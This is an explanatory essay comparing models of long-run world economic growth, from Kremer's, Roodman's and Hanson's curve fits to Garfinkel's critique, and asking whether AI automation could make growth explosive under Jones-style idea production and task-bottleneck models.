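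Five regions would fall into the predicted order by luck only once in 120 tries. The test is weaker than that suggests, because Kremer knew the order before he built the model, and large regions differ from small ones in more than population. The Old World, for example, also had more species worth domesticating and more neighbours to trade with. Archaeologists disagree about whether a small population explains Tasmania's simple toolkit. Discover's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude* describes Tasmania's 10,000 years of isolation as the longest in human history, so Tasmania is an extreme case even among these five. The comparison makes it plausible that population affected technology before 1500, but it doesn't establish that *B* was 1 or provide evidence about economies in which extra income no longer leads to extra children.

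Flinders Island also suggests that small societies can lose techniques, whereas Kremer's three steps allow only for gains.

### Roodman's model

Roodman allows for losses as well as gains, and for luck. Although he posted his paper on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026, he dated it June 2020, and its data stop in 2019.

His preferred series starts in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, for a gross world product of $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars. It ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion. For most dates before 1500, he estimates income per person from population. Because the oldest figures are so uncertain, he gives them about a third of the weight of the newest. After 1950 he keeps roughly one observation per decade, because annual figures contain booms and recessions that reverse themselves. He suspects these would make the long-run tendency to accelerate look weaker than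 it is.

Kremer had treated history as a smooth curve with an error added to each observation. Roodman objects that real shocks don't stay put. A plague that delays an invention by a century also delays everything built on it, and a lucky invention has the opposite effect. An error model for five-year gaps also turns out to be inconsistent with the same model applied to ten-year gaps, which is awkward when some ancient observations are thousands of years apart. So he borrowed from the mathematics of finance, where prices move randomly at every instant. His equation is:

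dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y) dt + σ·√(Y · Y^(1+B)) dW

The first term is hyperbolic growth, as before. The second, with *δ* below zero, is the steady loss of knowledge and equipment. The last adds a random nudge, *dW*, at each instant, and *σ* sets its strength. Roodman chose the square-root expression because it makes the equation solvable, and he admits it may not accurately reflect how random history has been.

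He had hoped that randomness would make the explosion possible instead of certain. In a plain-language account for Open Philanthropy, he describes twenty simulated histories that all start in 10,000 BCE. One explodes by 3000 BCE, and some still have not by 5000 CE. So chance greatly affects when the explosion happens but hardly affects whether it does.

The main estimate of *B* is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Exponential growth would need a *B* of zero, which is strongly inconsistent with the data. When Roodman simulates 10,000 histories from the starting point, actual output mostly stays between their 40th and 60th percentiles. When the simulations start from 2019, the median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The probability of no explosion is about 1 in 10^69.

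That last number assumes the equation is right. In the fitted model, losses outweigh growth only when world output is below about $70 million, so output would have to fall about a millionfold before decline took over. The model's random nudges are also small and continuous, so it leaves out sudden catastrophes such as a nuclear war. Someone who is 99% sure the equation is right could still put the probability of no explosion at up to 1%, far above Roodman's figure.

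The close fit is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Roodman fitted the model to the same history it reproduces. He ran a harder test by predicting each observation only from earlier ones. Output in 1820 came out at the 95th percentile of the histories simulated from data up to 1700, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. From 1990 onwards, every observation fell at a low percentile. The model thus underestimated growth throughout the nineteenth century and has overestimated it in recent decades, whereas a correct model would produce highs and lows in random order.

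The date also depends on choices about the data. The first four rows below use figures up to 2019, and the last two use figures only up to 2000.

| Data | Estimate of B | Median explosion year |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 |
| From 10,000 BCE, annual figures after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| From 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
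| From 1 million BCE, annual figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| From 10,000 BCE, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| The same, with Brad De Long's estimates of past output | 0.52 | 2022 |

Using annual figures moves the date by 26 years, more than the stated margin of error. An analyst who ran the preferred model on data up to 2000 would have expected an explosion in 2031, 31 years away. With nineteen more years of data, the model puts it in 2047, still 28 years away. The estimates of the economic historian Brad De Long, which go back a million years, give a date that has already passed.

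Fitting the model to population alone gives a median explosion date of 2175, presumably because the series includes the fall in fertility. Using output per person gives 2028, but that version fits badly. When it is started in 10,000 BCE, growth typically explodes before 6000 BCE.

### Checking 2047 by hand

The formula for the time left allows a quick check without random shocks. If the explosion comes in 2047, 28 years after 2019, then with *B* = 0.55 the growth rate in 2019 should have been 1/(0.55 × 28), or about 6.5%. Roodman's figures show 2.9%.

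Putting 2019 output into Roodman's fitted equation gives growth of about 7%, so the full model, which includes the shocks, has the same gap. Its forecast depends on the size of the economy and not on how fast it has been growing. Under the ten-thousand-year pattern, an economy of $73.6 trillion should grow at 6 or 7%, and the forecast has growth returning to that rate at once.

Suppose the calculation starts from the growth the world actually had, rounded to 3%. The time left is then 1/(0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years, which moves the explosion to 2080. The two paths imply very different growth rates along the way:

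| Year | World growth, explosion in 2047 | World growth, explosion in 2080 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 6.5% | 3.0% |
| 2026 | 8.7% | 3.4% |
| 2035 | 15% | 4.1% |
| 2040 | 26% | 4.6% |
| 2060 | no value | 9.3% |

World output has already fallen well short of the path to 2047. That path required output to rise by about 55% between 2019 and 2025, whereas growth at the recent average of 3.1% a year gives about 20%. The path to 2080 is still compatible with recent growth, because so far it barely differs from a steady 3% a year. By the mid-2030s, growth on this path would be about a percentage point higher, which would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary good decade. Growth would not reach 30% a year until the early 2070s.

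Even the later date assumes that growth immediately starts to accelerate again, with the same *B* as before, although world growth has slowed since the 1970s. Extending the slowdown instead would give no explosion.

Davidson, who used Roodman's work in his own 2021 report, gives more weight to the tendency of growth to accelerate than to the date the model predicts for an explosion. For decades, growth has been slower than the model predicts, which he thinks suggests that any explosion would come later. He also points out that growth's past acceleration depended on higher output leading to more people, a link that broke when richer families began to have fewer children. Growth would then accelerate again only if something took over the role of a growing population, and he thinks advanced AI might do so. On this reading, the timing depends on when such AI arrives, and a curve fitted to ancient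 farming societies provides very little evidence about that.

### What the infinity might mean

Output can't become infinite, so the model must fail before the date it predicts for this. Roodman doesn't think this makes the model worthless, partly for a reason from economic theory.

He gives an example with four inputs: labour, capital, skills and technology. The economy starts with one unit of each, and together they produce one unit of output a year. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills is like adding a second copy of the economy, so it doubles output. Doubling technology doubles output again, to 4. Reinvestment is now four times as large, so each input gains 4 units instead of 1 and goes from 2 to 6. Inputs have tripled, and output rises ninefold to 36. In the next generation, each input would grow sevenfold and output 49-fold.

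The standard growth model, which the economist Robert Solow introduced in the 1950s, avoids explosive growth by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate that nothing in the economy affects. Roodman objects that the model produces steady growth only because Solow built in that assumption. When the model instead lets people invest in technology as they do in factories, it almost never produces steady growth. In Roodman's version, growth can explode even if each new idea makes the next one harder to find, because a larger economy can also pay for more research.

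This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses hyperbolic growth as mere curve-fitting. But models of explosive growth make the strong assumption that people will keep turning extra output into more of every input, including more people. Theory alone can't establish whether they will.

Roodman suggests several reasons output might not reach infinity. New techniques take time to spread, whereas his equation lets each one act everywhere at once. Allowing for delays would prevent infinite output, though output could still become enormous. People might also change how much they invest as conditions change, and production uses up energy and materials.

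To explore that last limit, he adds natural resources to a simulated economy. The resources renew themselves slowly, and production depletes them. At first the stock of resources grows, which brings the take-off about a thousand years sooner. Then output rises so fast that it exhausts the resources, and production falls to almost nothing.

Roodman therefore takes the infinity as a sign of instability, which could end in a boom, a collapse or some mixture of the two. Another of his simulations shows that a small difference in starting conditions might decide the outcome. Two economies begin with the same population, but the second has about 0.3% less technology, capital and skills (0.03107 units of each, compared with 0.03117). The first stagnates for centuries and then grows explosively around 1800, while the second declines for ever.

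Both simulations fix in advance the share of output that goes to each use. But people who saw water or farmland running out might conserve it or find substitutes, which is one reason Roodman hopes the collapse is unrealistic.

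## Was the past one accelerating curve or a few separate jumps?

Roodman's equation treats the arrival of farming and of industry as parts of one continuous process, which speeds up as the economy gets bigger. Economic historians mostly describe a sequence of hunting and gathering, farming, and industry, each with its own growth rate. If they are right, the growth rate jumped on two or three occasions and was roughly steady in between. The steady growth of the past century then needs no special explanation, and the historical record doesn't imply that output will become infinite on any particular date.

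### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, turned this account into a model, which he revised until December 2000. He writes world output as a sum of exponential terms:

W(t) = c₁·2^(t/T₁) + c₂·2^(t/T₂) + c₃·2^(t/T₃) + c₄·2^(t/T₄)

Each *T* is the doubling time of one mode of growth, and each *c* is that mode's starting size. Each term grows at a constant rate, but the total growth rate rises because a fast term that starts out tiny eventually outgrows the slow ones. Suppose an old economy of size 1,000 doubles every 900 years, and inside it a new one of size 1 doubles every 15 years. Total growth starts at under 0.1% a year and is still only about 0.5% after a century. After two centuries it is above 4%, because the new economy now makes up nine tenths of the total.

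Hanson fitted the model to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. He took most of them from Brad De Long, whose series Roodman also tried, and replaced the oldest with newer estimates of prehistoric population. The four-term sum had an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbolic curve, which reached infinity in 2004.

That comparison gives the sum an advantage, because it has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has only two or three. One of the sum's four terms, which has a doubling time of 58 years and dominates from 1730 to 1903, also doesn't correspond to any known way of life. Hanson concedes that this term seems to be there only because the change from farming to industry was too slow for a plain sum to reproduce. The fit was visibly worse with three terms.

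His preferred version therefore drops the extra term and lets each transition be sudden or gradual. It combines an old mode *x* and a new mode *y* as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). If *a* is 1, this is an ordinary sum. A larger *a* makes the switch sharper, and an *a* near zero makes it more gradual. The estimates of *a* were 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for industry. Hanson thinks they differ because farming competed with hunting for land and labour, whereas farming and industry helped each other.

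| Mode | Doubling time, four-term sum | Dominant from | Doubling time, preferred version | Dominant from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The last row gives a doubling time of 6.3 years, which is faster than the world economy has ever grown. In the preferred version, the industrial transition is so gradual that it was only half complete in 2020, with growth still rising towards a final rate of nearly 12% a year. At the halfway point, the formula makes total growth the average of the two modes' rates, or between 5 and 6% a year, but actual growth around 2020 was about 3%. Hanson's model has therefore missed the recent slowdown much as Roodman's did, although it assumes jumps instead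 of a curve.

### How fast and how soon?

Hanson projects the next mode by assuming that it will speed up growth by about as much as earlier modes did. In his preferred version, farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. He adds a third ratio by treating the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size roughly every 34 million years, as the mode before hunting. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of the three ratios gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the next mode.

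The narrow range is misleading, because all three results rely on the same doubtful doubling time of 6.3 years. World output actually took 19 years to double after 2000. Using 19 years instead, the industrial economy grew only about 48 times as fast as the farming economy, and the two economic transitions imply a next doubling time of between four weeks and five months. The exact speed of a similar jump is therefore very uncertain, but even a five-month doubling time would be far faster than explosive growth requires.

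The next mode's arrival date is harder to estimate. Hanson first assumes that output grows by a similar factor in each mode. Output doubled 8.9 times under hunting and 7.6 times under farming. It had already doubled more than 9.2 times under industry by 2000, so the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. He then counts only doublings after a mode becomes dominant, which moves the dates to 2067 and 2075. Those dates again assume that output doubles every 6.3 years. If it doubles every 19 years, the same method gives dates in the 2160s or 2180s.

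Hanson also refitted the preferred version with data only up to 1900. The doubling time for industry hardly changed, at 6.4 years, but the date when industry became dominant moved from 2020 to 2060. He concluded that the model estimates growth rates more reliably than timing.

A few months before that paper, Hanson had reached a much later date by another route. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, an essay dated 1 June 1998, he started from saving and investment. Normally, people's impatience to consume limits how much they invest, which keeps growth slow. If good investments became plentiful enough, that limit would stop mattering and growth could become very fast. With the values he treats as standard, his equations reduce to:

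total growth = (p − n) × q / (1 − q)

Here *p* is the rate at which people discount the future (about 3% a year) and *n* is population growth. The quantity *q* is the share of capital used to make more capital, divided by the share of returns that investors keep. As *q* approaches 1, growth becomes unlimited. Hanson put *q* at 50% in 1905 and 68% in 1995. At that pace, *q* would reach 100% about 160 years after 1995, and he wrote that the fast mode might arrive in "roughly another century and a half".

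He doubted that any single technology could bring it sooner, because the technology would have to improve the return on even the worst investment being made. Free electricity, for example, would change little at first, since most of what consumers pay for electricity covers its delivery.

Four days later, in a mailing-list message titled *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson announced his growth modes and wrote that a faster mode might arrive within 50 years or so. His two dates, based on the same history and produced in the same week, were a century apart. The essay's date is no firmer, because he calculated *q* from growth rates at four dates, and the earliest rate covered only two countries.

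Hanson's claims became more modest as he revised the paper. In the May 2000 draft, he wrote that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century. The conclusion of the final version, which Holden Karnofsky quotes in *A note on historical economic growth*, has "could see" instead, and in the abstract of the December 2000 version Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode. The weaker wording is right because there have been only two transitions between economic modes, which is enough to show that jumps happen but not how regular they are.

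### Guesses about ancient populations

Both readings depend on very poor estimates of economic growth before about 1700. Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced the population figures that Michael Kremer used for 10,000 to 400 BCE. As far as he could tell, they all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

Many of the other ancient figures come from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). Guinnane's *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* describes the atlas's numbers for most countries before 1500 as little more than guesses. Hanson's data depend on the same atlas, because De Long took his population figures from it back to 10,000 BCE and estimated ancient output from population. The average error of 1.8% therefore shows a close fit to numbers that could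 be wrong by half.

Garfinkel then assumed the figures were accurate and fitted Roodman's growth equation to population, starting in 10,000 BCE and adding later observations one at a time. Until the data reached about 1750, the estimate of *B* was not significantly above zero, so steady exponential growth fitted acceptably. For data up to 1700, the range for *B* was roughly −0.2 to 0.5. When he gave longer intervals more weight, *B* was above zero for most of the period, but this depended mainly on one observation, covering 10,000 to 5000 BCE. Farming began in that interval, so the observation might equally reflect a separate jump.

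After 1750, *B* is clearly positive, but that also leaves open whether growth followed one accelerating curve or rose in separate jumps. Garfinkel points out that *B* would be above zero even for a made-up history with no growth before 1700 and a steady 2% a year afterwards. A positive *B* for the whole record shows that growth is faster than it used to be, which nobody disputes. Only data from before the Industrial Revolution can show whether growth was already speeding up.

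For those centuries, Garfinkel turned to archaeology. Researchers count the human remains, charcoal and other deposits that radiocarbon dating assigns to each period, then correct for decay to estimate how population changed. Most of the regional series show a large spurt, which the researchers often link to the start of intensive farming. In many, population then stays flat or falls for thousands of years. Garfinkel considers this weak evidence against a steady hyperbolic trend. He relied on published graphs without running his own statistics, and he gives about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon series are useless for this purpose.

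### Simple curves and complicated histories

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in the discussion below Garfinkel's review. He agreed that the ancient data are too noisy to use, and showed that the evidence for acceleration depends heavily on the population estimate for year 1. Suppose population grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have multiplied about 13,000 times over the previous ten thousand years, which is far too much, so growth must have sped up. But standard estimates for year 1 could easily be so far below the true figure that population only doubled by 1500. The same calculation then gives a factor of about 100, which is believable without any acceleration.

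Christiano thinks the single accelerating curve should be the default if the ancient data are set aside. A model with three exponentials has more parameters, so any one version of it starts out less probable and must fit the data better to make up for this. He argues that the only reason to consider three exponentials is the traditional view that there were two great revolutions, which rests on evidence no better than the figures Garfinkel rejects. He adds that growth since 1500, the part of the record with usable data, accelerated more or less continuously, and that three exponentials fit this period terribly.

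Garfinkel answers that a transition lasting a few centuries need not look like a sum of exponentials. Some of the growth after 1500 also came from maize and potatoes, which were brought from the Americas and grew on land that was poor for rice or wheat. Populations in Europe and China surged as a result. This could happen only once, and it had little to do with a larger population having more ideas.

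Garfinkel's positive case for a jump is that fossil fuels removed a limit on how much each person could produce. Farming societies had got nearly all their energy from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned. The change also started in one small place. China had about thirty times as many people as Britain and was similarly advanced, but historians credit it with very little technical progress while Britain industrialised, which is strange if population drove invention. Christiano regards this as noise, because a gap of a few centuries is tiny on a scale of ten thousand years. He thinks China would probably have industrialised fairly soon after Britain, but most of the historians Garfinkel read disagree.

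Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate rises in strict proportion to the size of the economy, which means a *B* of 1. Roodman thinks the real question is whether *B* is above zero, since his own estimate of 0.55 also leads to an explosion. Garfinkel accepted the point, but it doesn't make the early data any more informative, because Garfinkel's range for *B* up to 1700 includes zero.

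Roodman also objects that Hanson's model has no theory behind it. Taken literally, the model implies that the industrial economy already existed two million years ago, at first too small to notice, and has been doubling ever since. Hanson mentions a more sensible mechanism, in which a new growth mode becomes possible only once the economy is large or dense enough, but he didn't build it into the equations.

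Roodman concedes that growth may well accelerate in episodes, because his model could not account for the nineteenth-century surge as ordinary noise. English productivity, which is better documented than world output, does not neatly fit either a single curve or separate jumps. It stayed flat until 1600, which a smooth curve would not have done, and its later acceleration took more than two centuries, which is slow for a jump. The most reasonable conclusion is that growth changed pace gradually a few times, and that nobody knows whether it was speeding up before that.

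### A date or a probability

Extending a single accelerating curve gives a date for the explosion in growth. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2000) puts it at 2052, give or take ten years, close to Roodman's 2047. But AI Impacts found that the date depends on which stretch of history one extends. Growth from 500 to 1000 CE points to about 2100, while growth from 1300 to 1950 points to the late twentieth century.

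If past growth came in separate jumps, another jump is possible but not certain. Garfinkel thinks that after two past jumps, at least one more is likelier than not, though he gives no date for it. Davidson argues similarly that the growth rate has risen before for reasons nobody fully understands, so 120 years of steady growth can't rule out another rise. Roodman adds that a series of jumps could end in something like an explosion. If the next growth mode doubled output every two weeks and lasted eight doublings, it would be over in four months, and a mode a hundred times faster would follow. Hanson expects physical limits to stop such a sequence within a few decades at most.

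We can roughly estimate the chance of another jump by counting how many times output doubled in each growth mode. Hanson gives 8.9 doublings for hunting and 7.6 for farming. In the industrial mode, output had doubled at least 9.2 times by 2000 and has doubled about 1.3 times since, for a total of at least about 10.5 so far.

Suppose first that every doubling carries the same unknown risk, *λ*, of ending the current mode. The lengths of modes then follow an exponential distribution. A standard starting assumption treats *λ* as equally likely to have any order of magnitude. Updating on the two finished modes and the unfinished one gives:

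chance of at least *m* more doublings = (27 / (27 + m))²

The 27 doublings are the sum of 8.9, 7.6 and 10.5. At 3% growth a year, output doubles about 3.2 more times by 2100, which brings the total to 30.2. The chance that the industrial mode lasts until then is therefore (27/30.2)², or 80%, and the chance of a jump is 20%.

Alternatively, the lengths might follow a Pareto distribution, in which most modes are short but a few are immensely long. The calculation is the same, except that the logarithm of one plus the number of doublings replaces the number itself:

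chance of at least *m* more doublings = (6.89 / (4.44 + ln(11.5 + m)))²

| Assumption about the length of modes | Chance of a jump by 2100 | Median time left at 3% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto, standard starting assumption | 7% | 190 doublings, or about 4,400 years |
| Exponential, standard starting assumption | 20% | 11 doublings, or about 260 years |
| Exponential, every value of *λ* equally likely | 28% | 7 doublings, or about 165 years |

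All three rows use the same history, so their differences come entirely from assumptions made before looking at it. The Pareto version is the hardest to believe, because its median future multiplies world output by more than 10^56, and the Earth contains only about 10^50 atoms. Choosing between the other two is largely a matter of taste. Hanson's assumption that modes last a similar number of doublings would make the next jump overdue. A forecaster who reads the past as jumps can defend a chance of roughly one in five by 2100, but shouldn't be very confident in that estimate.

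The 20% is a starting estimate made without evidence about AI, which could raise or lower it. To raise it to 50%, a forecaster would need evidence four times as likely to appear if a jump is coming by 2100 as if it isn't. We also can't tell from the past jumps what would cause the next one. In 1400, industry was not growing unusually fast, and nobody had much reason to expect it to become the basis of the next economy. Hanson suggested that the next jump could come from computers that replace most human labour, partly because computing hardware was already doubling every year or two.

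Total output would give very little warning of a jump. Hanson simulated one that first becomes noticeable in 2041. Growth that year is only 6% above its previous rate (about 3.2% instead of 3%), and the difference the year before is less than 0.4%. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the preceding two million years.

An earlier sign would be a small part of the economy that grows much faster than the rest and continues to as it gets bigger. Scientific journals might have been such a sign in 1750, when their number was starting to double every 15 years while world output took about a century to double. Christiano applies the same reasoning to AI in his exchange with Garfinkel. If an automated sector doubled every one to two years, it would add about five percentage points to yearly growth by the time it made up a tenth of the economy, and about ten points one or two years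 later.

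## Why did growth stop accelerating, and could AI restart it?

The leading explanation is that people stopped having more children as their incomes rose. This broke the loop in Kremer's argument, in which more people had more ideas and the extra output supported still more people. Davidson dates the break to about 1880, and the growth rate at the frontier stopped rising about twenty years later.

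After 1880, growth in machines and technology still led to more of both, because a richer economy could build more factories and pay for more research. Whether this feedback is enough to keep growth accelerating depends on how quickly each runs into diminishing returns.

### Ideas get harder to find

For research, most of the literature uses an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

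TFP growth = θ · L^λ · A^(−β)

*A* is the level of TFP, *L* is the amount of research effort, and *θ* sets the general pace. The exponent *λ* (unrelated to the risk of a growth mode ending) is 1 if twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and lower if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* measures how much harder the next improvement gets as technology advances. A fixed number of researchers can keep TFP growing at a constant percentage if *β* is zero, but its growth rate falls every year if *β* is above zero.

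For growth to stay constant, L^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β. If research effort grows at rate *n* and TFP at rate *g*, this means that λn = βg, or:

g = λn / β

In the long run, then, the growth rate depends on how fast research effort grows, not on how much of it there is.

Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues supplied the best-known evidence on *β* in 2020, when they compared research effort with what it produced. Keeping up the doubling of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research effort had risen more than twentyfold since the 1930s, but TFP growth had not risen. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu take from this work an estimate of 0.32 for *λ* divided by *β*. If *λ* is 1, *β* is about 3.1, so each doubling of TFP multiplies the research effort needed for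 a further percentage point of growth by 2^3.1, or about 8.6.

With these values, research effort that grows by 4% a year sustains TFP growth of 4/3.1, or about 1.3% a year. Output per worker grows about one and a half times as fast as TFP, or roughly 2% a year, as it has in the United States.

Population growth alone could not have sustained this rate of TFP growth. If research effort had grown by only 1% a year, in line with the population, TFP growth would have settled at about 0.3%. The rest came from a rising share of people going into research, and that share can't rise forever. If research effort stopped growing in 2026, TFP growth would halve by about 2050 and fall to about 0.3% by 2100. Davidson considers stagnation highly plausible for this reason.

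The loop between people and ideas doesn't guarantee that growth accelerates. In Kremer's model, if land earns a third of output, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. If the *β* estimate of 3.1 also applied in the distant past, it would have taken 3.1% more people to hold the growth rate steady after that improvement, so the growth rate would have been almost constant. A smaller share for land or a lower *β* would bring the acceleration back, and nobody has measured research productivity that far back. But the loop may have been weak enough to fit Garfinkel's finding that growth before 1700 could have been roughly exponential.

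Erdil and Besiroglu list three facts in the theory's favour. First, growth accelerated while technology limited the size of the population. Second, world growth stopped accelerating in the mid-twentieth century, when population growth was slowing in middle- and high-income countries. Third, the fastest long-run economic growth and the fastest population growth have both been around 3% a year. The first two are weak tests, because economists knew them when they built the theory. Erdil and Besiroglu also cite statistical comparisons, which are more useful because the theory fits recent data on output, productivity and research better than its rivals do. They still give some weight to accounts in which institutions matter more than population.

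### Machines in place of researchers and workers

AI could take the place people once had in the loop if higher output paid for more AI systems and those systems produced more ideas.

If AI systems could do everything a researcher does, and became so plentiful that research effort grew by 40% a year, compounded continuously, Jones's formula would give long-run TFP growth of about 13%. Starting from 1.3%, growth would pass 6% after about five years. It would then level off at about 13%, because this example assumes research effort keeps growing at 40%. Growth would keep accelerating only if higher output made research effort grow faster still.

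Erdil and Besiroglu work out when that would happen. Let output be *A* times K^κ, where *K* is the stock of capital, including the computers that run AI. (They use other letters.) Now suppose output rises by 1%, and people invest a constant share of it:

- Capital ends up 1% higher, which adds κ% to output.
- Research spending also ends up 1% higher. By Jones's formula, this supports a level of TFP that is *λ*/*β*, or 0.32%, higher.

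The first 1% therefore returns as (κ + 0.32)%. If that is more than 1%, each round is bigger than the last and growth accelerates. The condition is:

λ/β + κ > 1

In a modern economy, *κ* is about a third, so the sum is about 0.65. This is why capital and technology couldn't sustain the acceleration by themselves once the population stopped responding to output. If AI and robots could do all the work, doubling the capital would amount to building a second copy of the economy, so *κ* would be 1 and the sum 1.32. With *κ* at 1, growth would accelerate for any positive value of *λ*/*β*, so the exact difficulty of finding ideas wouldn't matter. It would matter if land, energy or anything else that people can't quickly produce more of held *κ* below 1. On the 0.32 estimate of *λ*/*β*, growth would still accelerate as long as *κ* stayed above 0.68.

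Explosive growth doesn't necessarily need new ideas either. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that a computer able to match the human brain would cost about $15,000, assuming that hardware prices stay constant and AI software becomes as efficient as the brain. In their model, an economy that could add a worker for $15,000 and invested at least a fifth of its output would grow by more than 30% a year. A fifth is an ordinary saving rate for a Western country. The assumption about software is doubtful, and cheap hardware alone wouldn't produce such a worker.

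Other models have similar results. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek's review of the theoretical literature found that growth could become hyperbolic if AI automated both production and research, according to a summary in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). In a newer model, from the research group Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth may exceed 20% a year once AI does just 30% of all economically useful tasks, although growth above 30% requires AI to do about 50 to 70% of them.

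The models' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all assume machines that can substitute for people. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate published in Asterisk, Besiroglu's opponent argued that the further a model moves from the setting it was meant to explain, the more likely one of its simplifications is to matter. Besiroglu replied that farming and industry had both brought accelerations of about this size. He and Erdil gave about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They report that Davidson tentatively gave 30%, assuming sufficiently advanced AI exists.

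### Weak links

The main counterargument, which Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made in 2019, is that output depends on many tasks, and the ones people still do slowly can hold back the rest. In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones points out that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s, but we aren't 100 million times more productive.

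How much the slow tasks matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Below 1, tasks are complements, like the steps in making a car. At 0.5, a common assumption in this literature, the formula for output is simple:

output = 1 / (s/x + (1 − s)/z)

Here *s* is the automated tasks' original share of spending, *x* is how much of them the economy now does, and *z* is how much it does of everything else. Both *x* and *z* start at 1, so output does too. If half of all tasks become costless, *x* goes to infinity and the first term falls to zero. With *z* still at 1, output only doubles, to 1/0.5 = 2.

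That result assumes the people and machines that used to do the automated half stay idle. If they all move to the other half, *z* doubles as well and output rises to 4.

| Share of tasks that become costless | Output if nobody moves | Output if everybody moves to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 100% | no limit | no limit |

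Software is about 2% of the American economy, so by this formula unlimited free software would make Americans 2 to 4% richer. Most of the possible gain comes when AI takes over the last tasks, at the bottom of the table.

The table gives levels of output, not growth rates, which people on both sides of the argument sometimes confuse. Doubling output over ten years takes growth of 7% a year, and quadrupling it takes 15%. So even if bottlenecks limit the eventual gain, growth could far exceed the American peacetime record for a decade. This helps explain the fast growth in Epoch AI's model. Making 30% of tasks costless would at most double output, but if output doubled over four years, growth would average about 19% a year.

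The main question is therefore how fast automation proceeds. Jones and Tonetti (2026) tried to estimate this from American history in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They find that automation raises productivity mostly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, whose productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster. They estimate that if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened.

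Jones and Tonetti then simulate two futures. If AI continues the pattern of the private business sector since 1950, growth accelerates but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite in about 2060. These numbers are preliminary, and they depend on asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms automated in which year, a measurement they call "heroic".

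Optimists were not persuaded. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that nothing in the model is specific to AI, and that a growth economist would have recognised all its parts ten years ago. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), notes that growth in the fastest scenario reaches 13% by 2040, and argues that it should be at least 30% because automation will come sooner. Coey's objection is fair for the first simulation, which assumes that AI will resemble tractors and spreadsheets. It is less so for the second, in which growth explodes, but decades later than the optimists expect.

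The two camps agree on more than their forecasts suggest, and disagree mostly about how long some tasks will still require people. In an interview from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Jones said that if AI and robots could do every human task, the models economists use to understand history would predict explosive growth. He thinks good robots might take perhaps another decade of work after AI masters cognitive tasks.

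Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) calculate what might happen before then, also assuming an elasticity of 0.5. They wrote their paper, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. Depending on the scenario, GDP in 2030 is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher than it would be without AI. In the most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15% a year. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios.

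In all of them, faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1%, because physical work such as running experiments still limits research and four years is too short for extra ideas to accumulate. Korinek and colleagues regard this effect as a lower bound, since the model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether AI will speed up its own development.

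### Tests for an approaching explosion

If growth were about to explode, signs of it might appear first in other statistics. William Nordhaus, who worked on the growth survey that Davidson used, looked for them in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021).

He reasons that an explosion requires capital to take over from labour. As it does so, capital owners' share of income should rise, the stock of capital should grow relative to output, and productivity growth should speed up. Consumers should also spend a rising share of their money on information goods as these get cheaper. If that share falls instead, the goods are complements of everything else and behave like the free software above.

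Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near because most of his tests came out negative. Capital's share of income and information equipment's share of capital had both been rising, but so slowly that he put any growth explosion at least about a century away.

An obvious objection is that his data describe computers, which took over particular tasks but not whole jobs. Extending those trends assumes that AI will automate at the same pace. The capital share is also a poor early sign, because automation can both raise and lower it. Jones and Tonetti describe earlier work in which the share rises when machines take over new tasks and falls when machines improve, because the tasks they already do become cheaper. The two effects can cancel out for a long time while automation continues.

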